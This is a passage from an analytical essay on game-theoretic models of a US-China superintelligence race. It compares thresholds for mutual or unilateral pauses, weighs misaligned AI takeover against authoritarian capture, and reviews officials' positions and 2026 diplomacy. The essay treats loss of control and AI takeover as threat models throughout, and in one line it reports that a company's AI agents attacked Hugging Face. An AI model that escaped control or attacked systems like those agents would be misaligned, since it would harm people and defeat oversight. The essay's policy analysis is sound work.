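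C converts easily to v. If the winner takes all, losing is worth 0, winning 1 and catastrophe −C, so v = C/(1 + C). A C of 1.6 gives a v of 0.61, and a C of 8.9 gives a v of 0.90. If the winner doesn't take all, v = 1 − W/(1 + C), where W is the size of the winner's advantage, and W cancels out of both thresholds. W matters only because it changes how bad losing would be compared with catastrophe, although the paper treats it as an independent reason for or against a pause. Besides v, then, the model needs only the risk from racing, the speed gained by racing, and the lead.

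A lead changes the answer a great deal. The table uses the same 15% risk and the same σ.

| Frontrunner's chance of winning if both do the same | Frontrunner joins a mutual pause if v is above | Frontrunner pauses alone if v is above | Laggard joins a mutual pause if v is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.61 | 0.90 | 0.61 |
| 75% | 0.23 | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| 90% | −0.93 | 0.49 | 0.79 |

A country that would win nine times out of ten can pause alone at a v of about 0.5, because it would probably still win. This fits Aschenbrenner's view that a long lead leaves room for caution. But as the gap grows, the country behind becomes harder to bring into an agreement, since racing is its only real chance of winning. If Washington widened its lead before negotiating, it could pause more easily, but Beijing would be harder to persuade unless Washington offered something the model leaves out, such as a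 share of the benefits.

In the model, B depends on 1 − s, so a more dangerous race is automatically a faster one. If the risk from racing rises from 15% to 30%, the v needed for a mutual pause falls from 0.61 to 0.37, as one would expect. But the v needed to pause alone rises from 0.90 to 0.96, because the rival becomes so much faster that a pausing state almost never wins. If the risk doubles but the speed boost stays the same, both thresholds fall, to 0.23 and 0.75. Higher risk can therefore strengthen or weaken the case for pausing first, depending on whether cutting corners increases speed in proportion to the danger.

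The paper argues that a moratorium is becoming more plausible because people now think losing control would be worse. As evidence it cites open letters, opinion polls, Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, and international summits. Most of this evidence shows that people consider disaster more likely. In the model, that would be a higher risk from racing, not a higher C, which measures how bad the disaster would be. Governments can also become less concerned, as when Trump dismissed the warnings as a hoax.

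The model has only two players, who each choose once and cannot react, and the contest ends as soon as one of them succeeds. The paper is a preprint that has not been peer-reviewed. Two of its seven authors, Risto Uuk and Anthony Aguirre, are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence until it is safe. The choice of inputs deserves scrutiny for these reasons, though none of them makes the algebra wrong.

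### Enmity as a cause of accidents

Most of these models descend from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. It describes several teams that race to build the first powerful AI, each of which may skimp on safety to finish sooner. In this model, disaster becomes more likely as the number of teams grows and as the enmity between them increases, especially when taking risks matters more than skill. The payoffs are set so that disaster is never worse than the worst possible victory by a rival, a restriction that Roussel and colleagues lifted.

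An example simpler than their model shows how enmity reduces care. Two countries each choose a level of care between 0 and 1, which is also the chance that their system stays under control if they win. Care slows development, so a leader with a head start of 0.2 still wins if it takes up to 0.2 more care than its rival. An AI takeover is worth 0 to either country, winning is worth 1, and losing to a controlled system is worth v. If the leader's care is s, the laggard can overtake by taking just under s − 0.2, for a payoff of about s − 0.2. If it lets the leader win, it gets s × v. The laggard will stay behind only if s × (1 − v) is 0.2 or less.

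If the laggard's v is 0, the leader can set its care no higher than 0.2, which means an 80% risk of takeover. If v is 0.5, the limit is 0.4 and the risk is 60%. If v is 0.8, the leader can take every precaution. The numbers are extreme because the example leaves out luck, but the risk clearly falls as v rises. In the break-even formula, v affects how much each danger counts but not how likely it is, whereas here v changes m. The relevant v is the laggard's, so if China is behind, it is the CCP's opinion of an American victory. Talk of permanent military superiority over China lowers that v and, on this model, makes an American accident more likely. Aschenbrenner's promise of shared benefits and noninterference would raise it if Beijing believed the promise.

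Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that information also increases the danger. In the example, a laggard that knows the exact gap knows how much safety it has to give up to get ahead, while one that is unsure may give up safety for nothing. This is a problem for treaties, which need inspectors. Ideally, each country would learn from inspections whether the other had stopped, but not how far it had got.

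### Prisoner's dilemma or trust dilemma?

People who say that a race is inevitable usually mean that it is a prisoner's dilemma. People who think an agreement is possible tend to describe a trust dilemma, which is the stag hunt described earlier and is also called a coordination game in some models. The two games differ only in how a country ranks one pair of outcomes. The numbers below rank the outcomes for one country, with 4 as the best.

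| Outcome for a country | Prisoner's dilemma | Trust dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| It races and its rival holds back | 4 | 3 |
| Both hold back | 3 | 4 |
| Both race | 2 | 2 |
| It holds back and its rival races | 1 | 1 |

In a prisoner's dilemma, a country has no reason to keep a promise to hold back unless the promise is enforced, but in a trust dilemma, each country keeps its promise if it is confident that the other will. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if each country would rather win alone than have both hold back, and a trust dilemma if the preference is reversed.

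Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that the race camp's own premises make the race a trust dilemma. The case for racing assumes that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and act mainly to survive. Katzke and Futerman accept both assumptions but argue against racing. If the advantage is decisive, a nuclear rival has reason to attack the project before it succeeds. A system that could overpower every army would also be extremely dangerous if its makers lost control of it. To get that far ahead of every other system, it would have to improve extremely fast, leaving little time to develop ways of controlling it. Whoever controlled it at home could also overthrow the government that built it.

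They think a state racing to build superintelligence could avoid a high risk of war in only three ways. Its rivals might not realize what superintelligence means, but then there would be no race to win. It might keep the project secret, but data centers and power supplies are too large to hide. Or its rivals might expect to win themselves, but that requires a close race with no time to spare for safety. A lead large enough to leave time for safety therefore also gives rivals a reason to attack. Spying could reduce that risk, since a rival that can steal the technology has less reason to attack, but it would also eliminate the lead.

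The paper's numerical example shows how sensitive the conclusion is to its assumptions. The United States is about to develop superintelligence and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it. If it holds back, it sees a 20% chance that China will build one, which it regards as equally bad whether or not China controls it. Building is worth 0.9 and holding back 0.8, so the United States builds, although this endangers everyone. This example sets v, the value of a Chinese-controlled superintelligence, to 0. If the Chinese system also has a 10% chance of escaping control, and a world without superintelligence is worth as much as winning, the United States should hold back at any v above about 0.56. Even at a v of 0, it should hold back if it thinks the chance of China going ahead is below 10%, and a reliable inspection system could bring its estimate that low without changing anyone's values.

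Katzke and Futerman contrast this with a remark by the physicist Arthur Compton about the possibility that the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere. He said it was "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity. Read literally, his remark implies a v very close to 1. Katzke and Futerman call this position extreme and rely only on the weaker claim that a state which cares mainly about survival gains nothing from building superintelligence if its rival has given it up.

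That claim is also the weakest part of the argument. A government that wants supremacy for its own sake, or wants the wealth and medicine that superintelligence might bring, does gain by building alone, and if it gains enough, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma again. Trump's slogan about winning doesn't sound like that of a government interested only in survival. The payoff table in *The Manhattan Trap* also appears to contain a slip. It gives 2 to a state that holds back against a racing rival and 0 to the rival, while mutual racing gives each state 1. With those numbers, holding back would always be best and there would be no dilemma. The 2 and the 0 need to be swapped to match the text.

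### How much risk is enough?

One game turns into the other at the 10% threshold described earlier, from *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*. The post was partly a reply to Hunter Ash, who argued on social media that deterrence can't work for superintelligence as it does for nuclear weapons, because building the system and using it are the same act. On this argument, a country that holds back has nothing to retaliate with if its rival secretly builds an aligned system. Ash concluded that an agreement makes sense only if the chance of doom is "well north of 50%".

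The general threshold is W/(W + D), where W is how good winning is and D is how bad doom is, both compared with nobody building anything. The post gets 10% by making doom nine times as bad as winning is good. Making it 99 times as bad would lower the threshold to 1%. The post also assumes that losing is exactly as bad as winning is good, which makes the threshold (1 − v)/2. A v of 0.8 gives 10%, and a v of 0 gives 50%. Someone who puts the threshold well above 50% must then have a v below 0, which means they prefer doom to losing. Ash probably didn't intend that. He may have been thinking about whether a country should keep pausing while it suspects cheating, which is a harder question than whether it would cheat first.

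In the comments, the post's author notes that the threshold assumes only the winner's system can escape. If the loser's system can escape too, then at high enough risks pausing is better even when the rival races, because a second reckless project adds to the danger without removing the first. But if each country would gain more by winning than it would lose by losing, both may prefer a mutual race to a mutual pause when the risk of doom is very low.

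Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), researchers at the American research organization RAND, reached a similar dividing line in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*. They model two countries that develop AGI at either a baseline or an accelerated pace. Accelerating raises a country's chance of coming first, and its gain is that increase multiplied by the difference in value between coming first and coming second. If either country accelerates, both suffer a loss from the added danger. The race is a prisoner's dilemma if the gain from accelerating against a cautious rival is larger than that loss, and a coordination game if it is smaller.

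Suppose coming first is worth 100 and coming second 40, and that a country that accelerates alone raises its chance of coming first from 50% to 80%. Before counting the danger, its expected payoff rises by 18, from 70 to 88. If catastrophe would leave it with nothing, a risk of about 20% cancels that gain. If coming second were worth 70, the gain would fall to 9 and a risk of about 10% would cancel it. With the original payoffs, if accelerating raised the chance of coming first only to 60%, the gain would be 6. The policy can therefore change because people fear an accident more, mind losing less, or doubt that speed much affects who wins.

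In this model a country should never slow down alone, because Abraham and colleagues assume that one accelerating country exposes both to the full danger and a second adds nothing to it. A cautious country therefore faces the same risk as a reckless one and is more likely to lose. Abraham and colleagues mention that two accelerating countries might be more dangerous than one. If so, slowing down alone would lower m and could make sense at a high enough v.

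In another version of the model, the countries choose again in every round, AGI may arrive in any round, and until then they earn returns from ordinary AI. If AGI is unlikely to arrive soon, those returns matter most. The countries can then sustain restraint by each threatening to accelerate forever if the other does, as long as mutual restraint earns more in the meantime than mutual acceleration. If AGI is likely to arrive in the next round, the threat doesn't deter, because there may be no later round in which to carry it out. Both camps expect superintelligence soon, which is a reason to expect agreements to fail. Without such threats, countries will hold back only if caution earns more in the meantime than accelerating alone, which is hard to believe of companies whose revenue depends on having the best model.

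*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), a second RAND paper, reaches a more pessimistic conclusion about repetition. It begins with a prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation would bring the most economic growth, but the United States and China sabotage each other. Adding powerful new weapons, repeated rounds or the possibility of a preemptive strike makes the rivalry worse. Conditions for cooperation appear only when Root adds existential and systemic risks that accumulate, such as misuse, misalignment and proliferation. Abraham and colleagues likewise find that cooperation depends on both countries believing in the shared danger and being able to check on each other.

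### The same inputs in three models

The models use different scales, so their recommendations are hard to compare as published. The next table puts three of the models on the v scale and shows how high the risk from racing must be before neither country gains by breaking a mutual pause. For the first two models, a country that races against a cautious rival comes first 82% of the time, as in Roussel and colleagues' example. In the forum post, a country that builds alone always wins.

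| v | Roussel and colleagues | Abraham and colleagues | *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 39% | 39% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 19% | 18% | 25% |
| 0.8 | 8% | 7% | 10% |

The models give similar thresholds at any given v, and switching models moves the threshold much less than raising v from 0 to 0.8 does. The forum post's thresholds are higher mainly because it assumes that a pause leaves the world as it is, whereas the other two models assume that somebody builds superintelligence anyway and the pausing country may still win. Amodei's old estimate of 10% to 25% lies above all three thresholds if v is 0.8, below all three if v is 0, and spans them if v is 0.5. At the 5% median from the 2023 survey, a mutual pause would be unstable in every row.

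The blogger's simulation fits this pattern too. Its author has a v of 0.80 to 0.84, and the typical reader puts the chance of doom in a race at about 15%, so all three models imply that a mutual pause would hold. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a country with no lead should not pause alone at the same v. The simulation likewise ranks a consortium above a race and a race above withdrawal.

The models differ more on a unilateral slowdown. At a 15% risk, slowing down alone is the better choice in Roussel and colleagues' model only if v is above 0.90, and never in the other two. The difference depends on whether one country's caution reduces the total danger. It does in Roussel and colleagues' model, because only the winner's system can escape and the cautious country sometimes wins, but not in the RAND model, where the rival's haste endangers everyone equally.

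These comparisons also give both countries the same v and the same estimate of the risk, which is probably wrong, though nobody has asked Chinese leaders for their numbers. Suppose both governments put the risk from racing at 15%, but Washington's v is 0.8 and Beijing's is 0.3, because Beijing fears an American superintelligence more than Washington fears a Chinese one. In Roussel and colleagues' model, Washington would keep to a mutual pause because the risk is above its threshold of 8%, but Beijing would break it because the risk is below its threshold of 27%.

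## Is the weighing of these two dangers the real source of disagreement?

It is for some people. They would switch policies if they decided that a misaligned takeover was more likely, or that a Chinese superintelligence would be less terrible. They tend to fear both, but most of their arguments with each other are about what slowing down would do, especially how China would respond. Others would probably keep their policy even if both dangers disappeared.

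The common explanation is that the camps differ over how likely or how bad the two dangers are, and that can be checked. The formula also includes how a policy changes m and a, so one could call all of this a disagreement about weights, but then the explanation could never be wrong.

### Whose policy would change?

The crux test is whether changing one weight in a person's position would change their recommendation. Few of these people have said what would change their minds, so most answers in the table are inferences from their arguments.

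| Position | If m were very different | If v were very different |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei: slow down, but within the American lead | Changes. He says Anthropic would stop if it thought AI couldn't be built safely | Changes. A high v would justify slowing for longer than the lead |
| Lifland: pause, negotiate, resume if talks fail | Changes. A tiny m would make the pause pointless | Changes. With a high v he could keep pausing after talks failed |
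| Aschenbrenner: build a lead, then spend some of it on safety | Partly changes. With a tiny m he would have no need to spend it | Survives, if racing really does produce a lead |
| Bessent, taken literally: never pause while China continues | Changes, if pausing cut m by more than it raised a | Changes, if m is substantial and pausing would lower it |
| Andreessen: build as fast as possible | Changes, if m were substantial | Survives, unless v is almost 1 |
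| Yudkowsky and Soares: ban superintelligence | Changes only if m fell enormously | Survives |

In the last two rows, m is so extreme that v hardly matters. Suppose Andreessen puts m at 1%, and slowing down unilaterally would remove that risk but raise a from 10% to 30%. Slowing is then better only if v is above 0.95. Yudkowsky and Soares expect almost no value from a superintelligence, whoever builds it. Suppose they thought a world without superintelligence was half as good as one with superintelligence under accountable control. Even with no danger from China, building it would then make sense only if m were below 50%. They would therefore still want a ban if they accepted everything Andreessen believes about the CCP.

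Other people have reasons that don't depend on either danger. Huang's company sold the chips, and Sacks objected to rules that might shut out newer competitors. Some people who want AI to slow down have unrelated reasons too. In *China's Not the Problem. We Are* (The New York Times, May 2026), an interview with Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, Ross Douthat listed Americans' worries about AI, which included lost jobs, social and cultural change, and data centers near their homes, as well as the apocalypse. Someone who opposes a data center because of its noise would still oppose it if m were zero and China had no AI.

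The Trump administration's vocabulary makes it harder to tell who belongs in this group. Officials now say "super intelligence" when they mean AI in general, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). On November 20 Bessent argued that American companies must keep their lead because it is the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models that hackers are already using in cyberattacks. A person can agree with him without believing that anyone will ever build a system far beyond human ability, and so without any view on m or v.

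### Is China racing to superintelligence?

In the worked example, an American slowdown raises *a* from 10% to 30% because China keeps racing. If China isn't racing, *a* might hardly rise. With the other figures unchanged, a person with a *v* of 0 should slow down if *a* would stay below 20%, and a person with a *v* of −1 should slow down if it would stay below about 14%. Two people can therefore agree that capture is as bad as takeover and still choose opposite policies because they disagree about what Beijing is trying to do.

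Rendall and colleagues don't see in AI development the secrecy and technology controls that surrounded the nuclear arms race. They quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance and says the story of China racing to superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Some of those actors probably believe it. Others may be exaggerating the threat, since much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which have inside information and an interest in competitive policies. Washington has not consistently acted as if it were in a race either, since it has repeatedly loosened its own chip controls.

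Mateusz came to a similar view of the CCP in early 2025, finding that AI was one of its many priorities and that it seemed mostly interested in particular applications. He also recalls the 2024 report in which a congressional commission on China proposed a Manhattan Project-style program to build AGI. The journalist Garrison Lovely pointed out that the commission cited no evidence that the Chinese government wanted AGI in order to gain a decisive advantage.

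Chan gives the most detailed account of what China is doing instead. Its companies want smaller and cheaper models, and give many away so that people around the world will adopt them. The government wants AI in factories, delivery services and hospitals, partly because China's labor force peaked more than a decade ago and young people don't want factory jobs. He doubts that Beijing has a secret AGI project, because one would need so many chips and so much electricity that the United States would notice.

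Chan's best evidence is that Beijing discouraged Chinese AI companies from buying Nvidia's H200 after Trump allowed its sale to China. The companies badly wanted the chip, which was better than anything China could previously buy legally, but Beijing didn't want to depend on the United States and wanted to support its own chipmakers. Chan argues that a government sprinting toward AGI would have bought as many as it could before Washington changed its mind. Six months later, Bessent was still describing "a paucity of orders."

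There is also evidence of Chinese interest in superintelligence. Eddie Wu, the chief executive of Alibaba, said in September 2025 that AGI was only a starting point and that the goal was superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues cite an NBC News report from October 2025 that China was beginning to talk about it. Chan agrees that some Chinese founders sound somewhat like their American counterparts, and that people at DeepSeek may believe in superintelligence more strongly than officials do. The state is also building much of what a race would need by adding electricity very quickly, putting data centers near wind and solar power in the western provinces, and supporting Chinese chipmakers.

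Company founders' ambitions matter even if Beijing doesn't share them. Chan describes a system in which the Party sets the rules, requires companies to register their models, and has cracked down on internet companies before. If a Chinese company built a superintelligence that obeyed its makers, the Party could probably take control of it, even if it had never planned to build one.

Beijing's refusal of the H200 shows only that it wasn't sprinting in 2026. A government preparing for a long contest might also give up good foreign chips now to have its own later, and Chan himself calls this a medium-to-long-term bet. Douthat put to him the hawk's case that if superintelligence is two to six years away, a lead of three to six months over an authoritarian rival may be extremely important, and a slowdown could give it away. Chan replied that nobody can know the timeline. A short timeline would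 also work against China, which would have less time to make the chips it is waiting for. Bessent thinks China is probably "many years behind" on them.

All this makes a large rise in *a* less likely if America slows down for a few months. It is much less reassuring about a slowdown of several years, and not at all reassuring about whether American behavior will persuade Beijing to start racing. On September 13, the day after Amodei published his essay, the head of China's Ministry of State Security, Chen Yixin, wrote that "certain nations and organizations" could now find software vulnerabilities at scale and carry out complex hacking. He called this a serious risk to China's critical infrastructure, according to The Korea Times' *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China* (2026). A security minister who thinks this way has a reason to want a race, though Chen did not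 announce one.

### Would an agreement remove the trade-off?

If China slowed down too and both sides could check, slowing would lower m without raising a. Almost anyone who fears either danger should then prefer it to racing. Asking people whether they would accept a mutual slowdown if they were certain of China's compliance is therefore another way to find out their real reasons. Someone who says no may think m is tiny, want the profits or the medicine sooner, or want supremacy for its own sake. The two dangers themselves justify refusing only if racing would reduce a much more than an agreement would and capture is very bad. In the worked example with v = −1, racing beats the mutual slowdown, 0.80 to 0.72, if racing brings a down to zero.

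Bessent rejects a pause on the grounds that China won't pause, which suggests he might accept one if China did. Trump might still refuse. He has said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence and called the technology "almost completely good", though he also told the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen that "we have to watch it" (VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*).

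Beijing's first reaction to Amodei's plan was discouraging. Guo Jiakun, a Foreign Ministry spokesman, said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global governance of AI, and that all parties should work together. The Global Times called the plan a "Cold War playbook". Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society told the AP she thought Beijing would ask what cooperation on safety could mean if the United States was also restricting its access to advanced computing power. Amodei wants tighter chip controls to give America time to slow down, but those controls make it harder to get the agreement that would let it slow down for longer.

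The two governments were talking nonetheless. Their trade negotiators discussed AI before Xi's visit to Washington in late September (China Daily, *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues*, 2026), while Trump was rejecting guardrails in public (Roytburg, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, 2026). At the summit, he and Xi agreed to set up a safety channel (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). The White House also announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). When Bessent described the dialogue's agenda on November 10, he warned against illusions about the two countries' differences (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

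Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Three days earlier, the Commerce Department had moved to restrict the advanced chips that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centers. Bessent said afterward that the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes, and that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own. The Chinese news agency Xinhua reported only that Xi had told Trump the two countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control" (Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026)). VOA noted that the agreement does not appear in any written statement from the talks. Neither government has explained how it would work or be monitored, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. The presidents planned to meet again in Miami in mid-December,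 with tariffs still unresolved.

The understanding is broader than the 2024 one about nuclear weapons, but it does not address how fast either country develops AI. It could reduce the chance of an accidental war, but it barely changes m or a, and Bessent said it would not affect the competition. The understanding may also be hard to keep. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that the Chinese military has sought to use AI to make decisions faster than its adversaries, and a country that kept humans involved could not easily tell whether its rival was doing the same.

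A limit on the pace of development would be even harder to verify. If Chan is right that a huge secret data center would be visible, each side could be fairly sure that the other didn't have one. But most of the relevant computing happens in known data centers. An inspector would need to learn whether the chips there were serving customers or training a stronger model, and a satellite can't show that. Chan thinks neither country would let the other's inspectors in, because "we don't trust them and they don't trust us". Technical solutions might make inspection less intrusive, but he thinks it is far too early for a treaty and would start by sharing approaches to safety.

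Rendall and colleagues add that, as algorithms improve, developers will probably be able to build superintelligence with ordinary hardware that many people own. An agreement based on counting advanced chips would then stop working. It might still last through the few years that Amodei wants, but a ban of the kind that Yudkowsky and Soares recommend would have to last much longer, so it would need some other way to detect cheating.

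Douthat suspects that only a disaster would change the politics, just as the use of nuclear weapons in 1945 made later negotiations about them possible. Chan thinks a major cyberattack or biological attack involving AI might lead each country to pause without a treaty, because each would see the danger for itself. Such an event would raise both governments' estimates of m in the formula, but it would not help them verify a pause.

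### Would the winner keep the prize?

The weighing also depends on how much the first country to build a superintelligence would gain. If China got there first but America could recover, the result would be a bad decade or two, which is much less bad than authoritarian capture. Suppose that only some Chinese wins in the worked example become permanent, and every other figure stays the same. Even for someone who thinks permanent Chinese rule would be as bad as an AI takeover (a v of 0), slowing is better if less than about 53% of Chinese wins would be permanent.

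There are some reasons to expect that a lead in superintelligence would not let one country dominate the others. Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks countermeasures could protect a nuclear deterrent even from an attacker with superintelligence. They also cite writers who expect spies to erase any lead. Mateusz points out that much stronger countries often fail to impose their will. The United States was far more powerful than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, but did not get the governments it wanted. The people of North Sentinel Island have driven away outsiders with Stone Age technology.

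These cases are weaker evidence against Chinese dominance than against American dominance. Outsiders could easily conquer North Sentinel if they were willing to kill its inhabitants, but Mateusz asks whether a country could impose its values without doing morally unacceptable harm. A dictatorship might accept more harm. Mateusz also points out that an AI could be dangerous enough to destabilize civilization without being reliable enough to give one country control of the world. If he is right, a falls and m does not, which strengthens the case for slowing down. The main reason to think otherwise is Aschenbrenner's fear that a few months could be decisive.

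### Similar fears, different policies

Amodei and Bessent both think a Chinese lead would be a grave danger. They disagree about slowing down because Amodei has a much higher m, or at least talks about it much more. The common explanation works in this case, although they differ on m rather than v.

This explanation works less well for Amodei and Lifland, who share both fears but disagree about how long alignment will take, and so about how badly America needs a deal with China. They would still disagree about this if they swapped their values of v.

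Chan's position doesn't fit either camp. He would keep the current chip controls, partly because even a few months' lead lets American companies test their own defenses before a Chinese model can attack them. But he thinks the idea of an all-out race has made the United States reckless. Douthat asked him which he feared more, unprecedented Chinese cyberwarfare or a rogue AI that crashes the American power grid. Chan agreed that these were the dangers to balance, but added a third, a terrorist group that uses American and Chinese models together to hide where an attack came from. Both governments would want to prevent that, so talking to Beijing serves American interests whichever of Douthat's two dangers is worse. Chan considers total takeover by a superintelligence less pressing than any of these, so his case for caution doesn't depend on a high m.

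Rendall and colleagues share Aschenbrenner's fear of permanent totalitarian rule, but they reject his policy for largely unrelated reasons. They doubt that China would let America reach superintelligence without starting a war, and they doubt that the Trump administration would use a lead to work on safety.

### What changed people's minds?

People who have changed their position offer a better test than those who haven't, because we can ask which belief changed. Amodei is the clearest case. Between January and September 2026 he came to want a slowdown without fearing China any less, because he had changed his mind about m and about how much extra time could lower it.

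Altman seems to have moved for similar reasons, although not as far. In 2023 he warned the Senate that regulation could slow American industry so much that "China or somebody else makes faster progress". In September 2026 he agreed with Amodei within hours, two months after his own company's agents attacked Hugging Face. But in 2023 he also proposed an international agency for superintelligence, so even then he did not think only competition mattered.

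Aschenbrenner moved the other way between 2021 and 2024, when he came to expect an intelligence explosion. This raised his estimate of both dangers, but he concluded that America should get further ahead. Amodei watched AI begin to speed up its own development in 2026 and concluded that America should slow down. They responded to the same change in forecast in opposite ways, and their different expectations of what a lead would achieve probably explain this better than v does.

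Alexandr Wang's change is the hardest to interpret. In 2023, as an AI entrepreneur, he said that the United States was in "a relatively precarious position" and had to move fastest. Two years later he and Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, helped write the warning that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control for fear of falling behind. On November 22, 2026, when he was Meta's chief AI officer, he wrote that it was hard to imagine humanity keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than people in every field. He said society should not accept a "handover" to AI and wanted researchers to leave the "default path".

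Taken literally, this is a very high m, at least for a system that strong. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, reposted the essay and called for an urgent pause and a ban on superintelligence. Wang, as VOA reports him, asked for AI that gives people more autonomy, which falls short of a pause. His employer, Meta, was still racing. In August Mark Zuckerberg had praised measures that "accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". If Wang now believes what he wrote and still helps Meta build stronger models, then either m is not a crux for him or he thinks leaving would not lower it.
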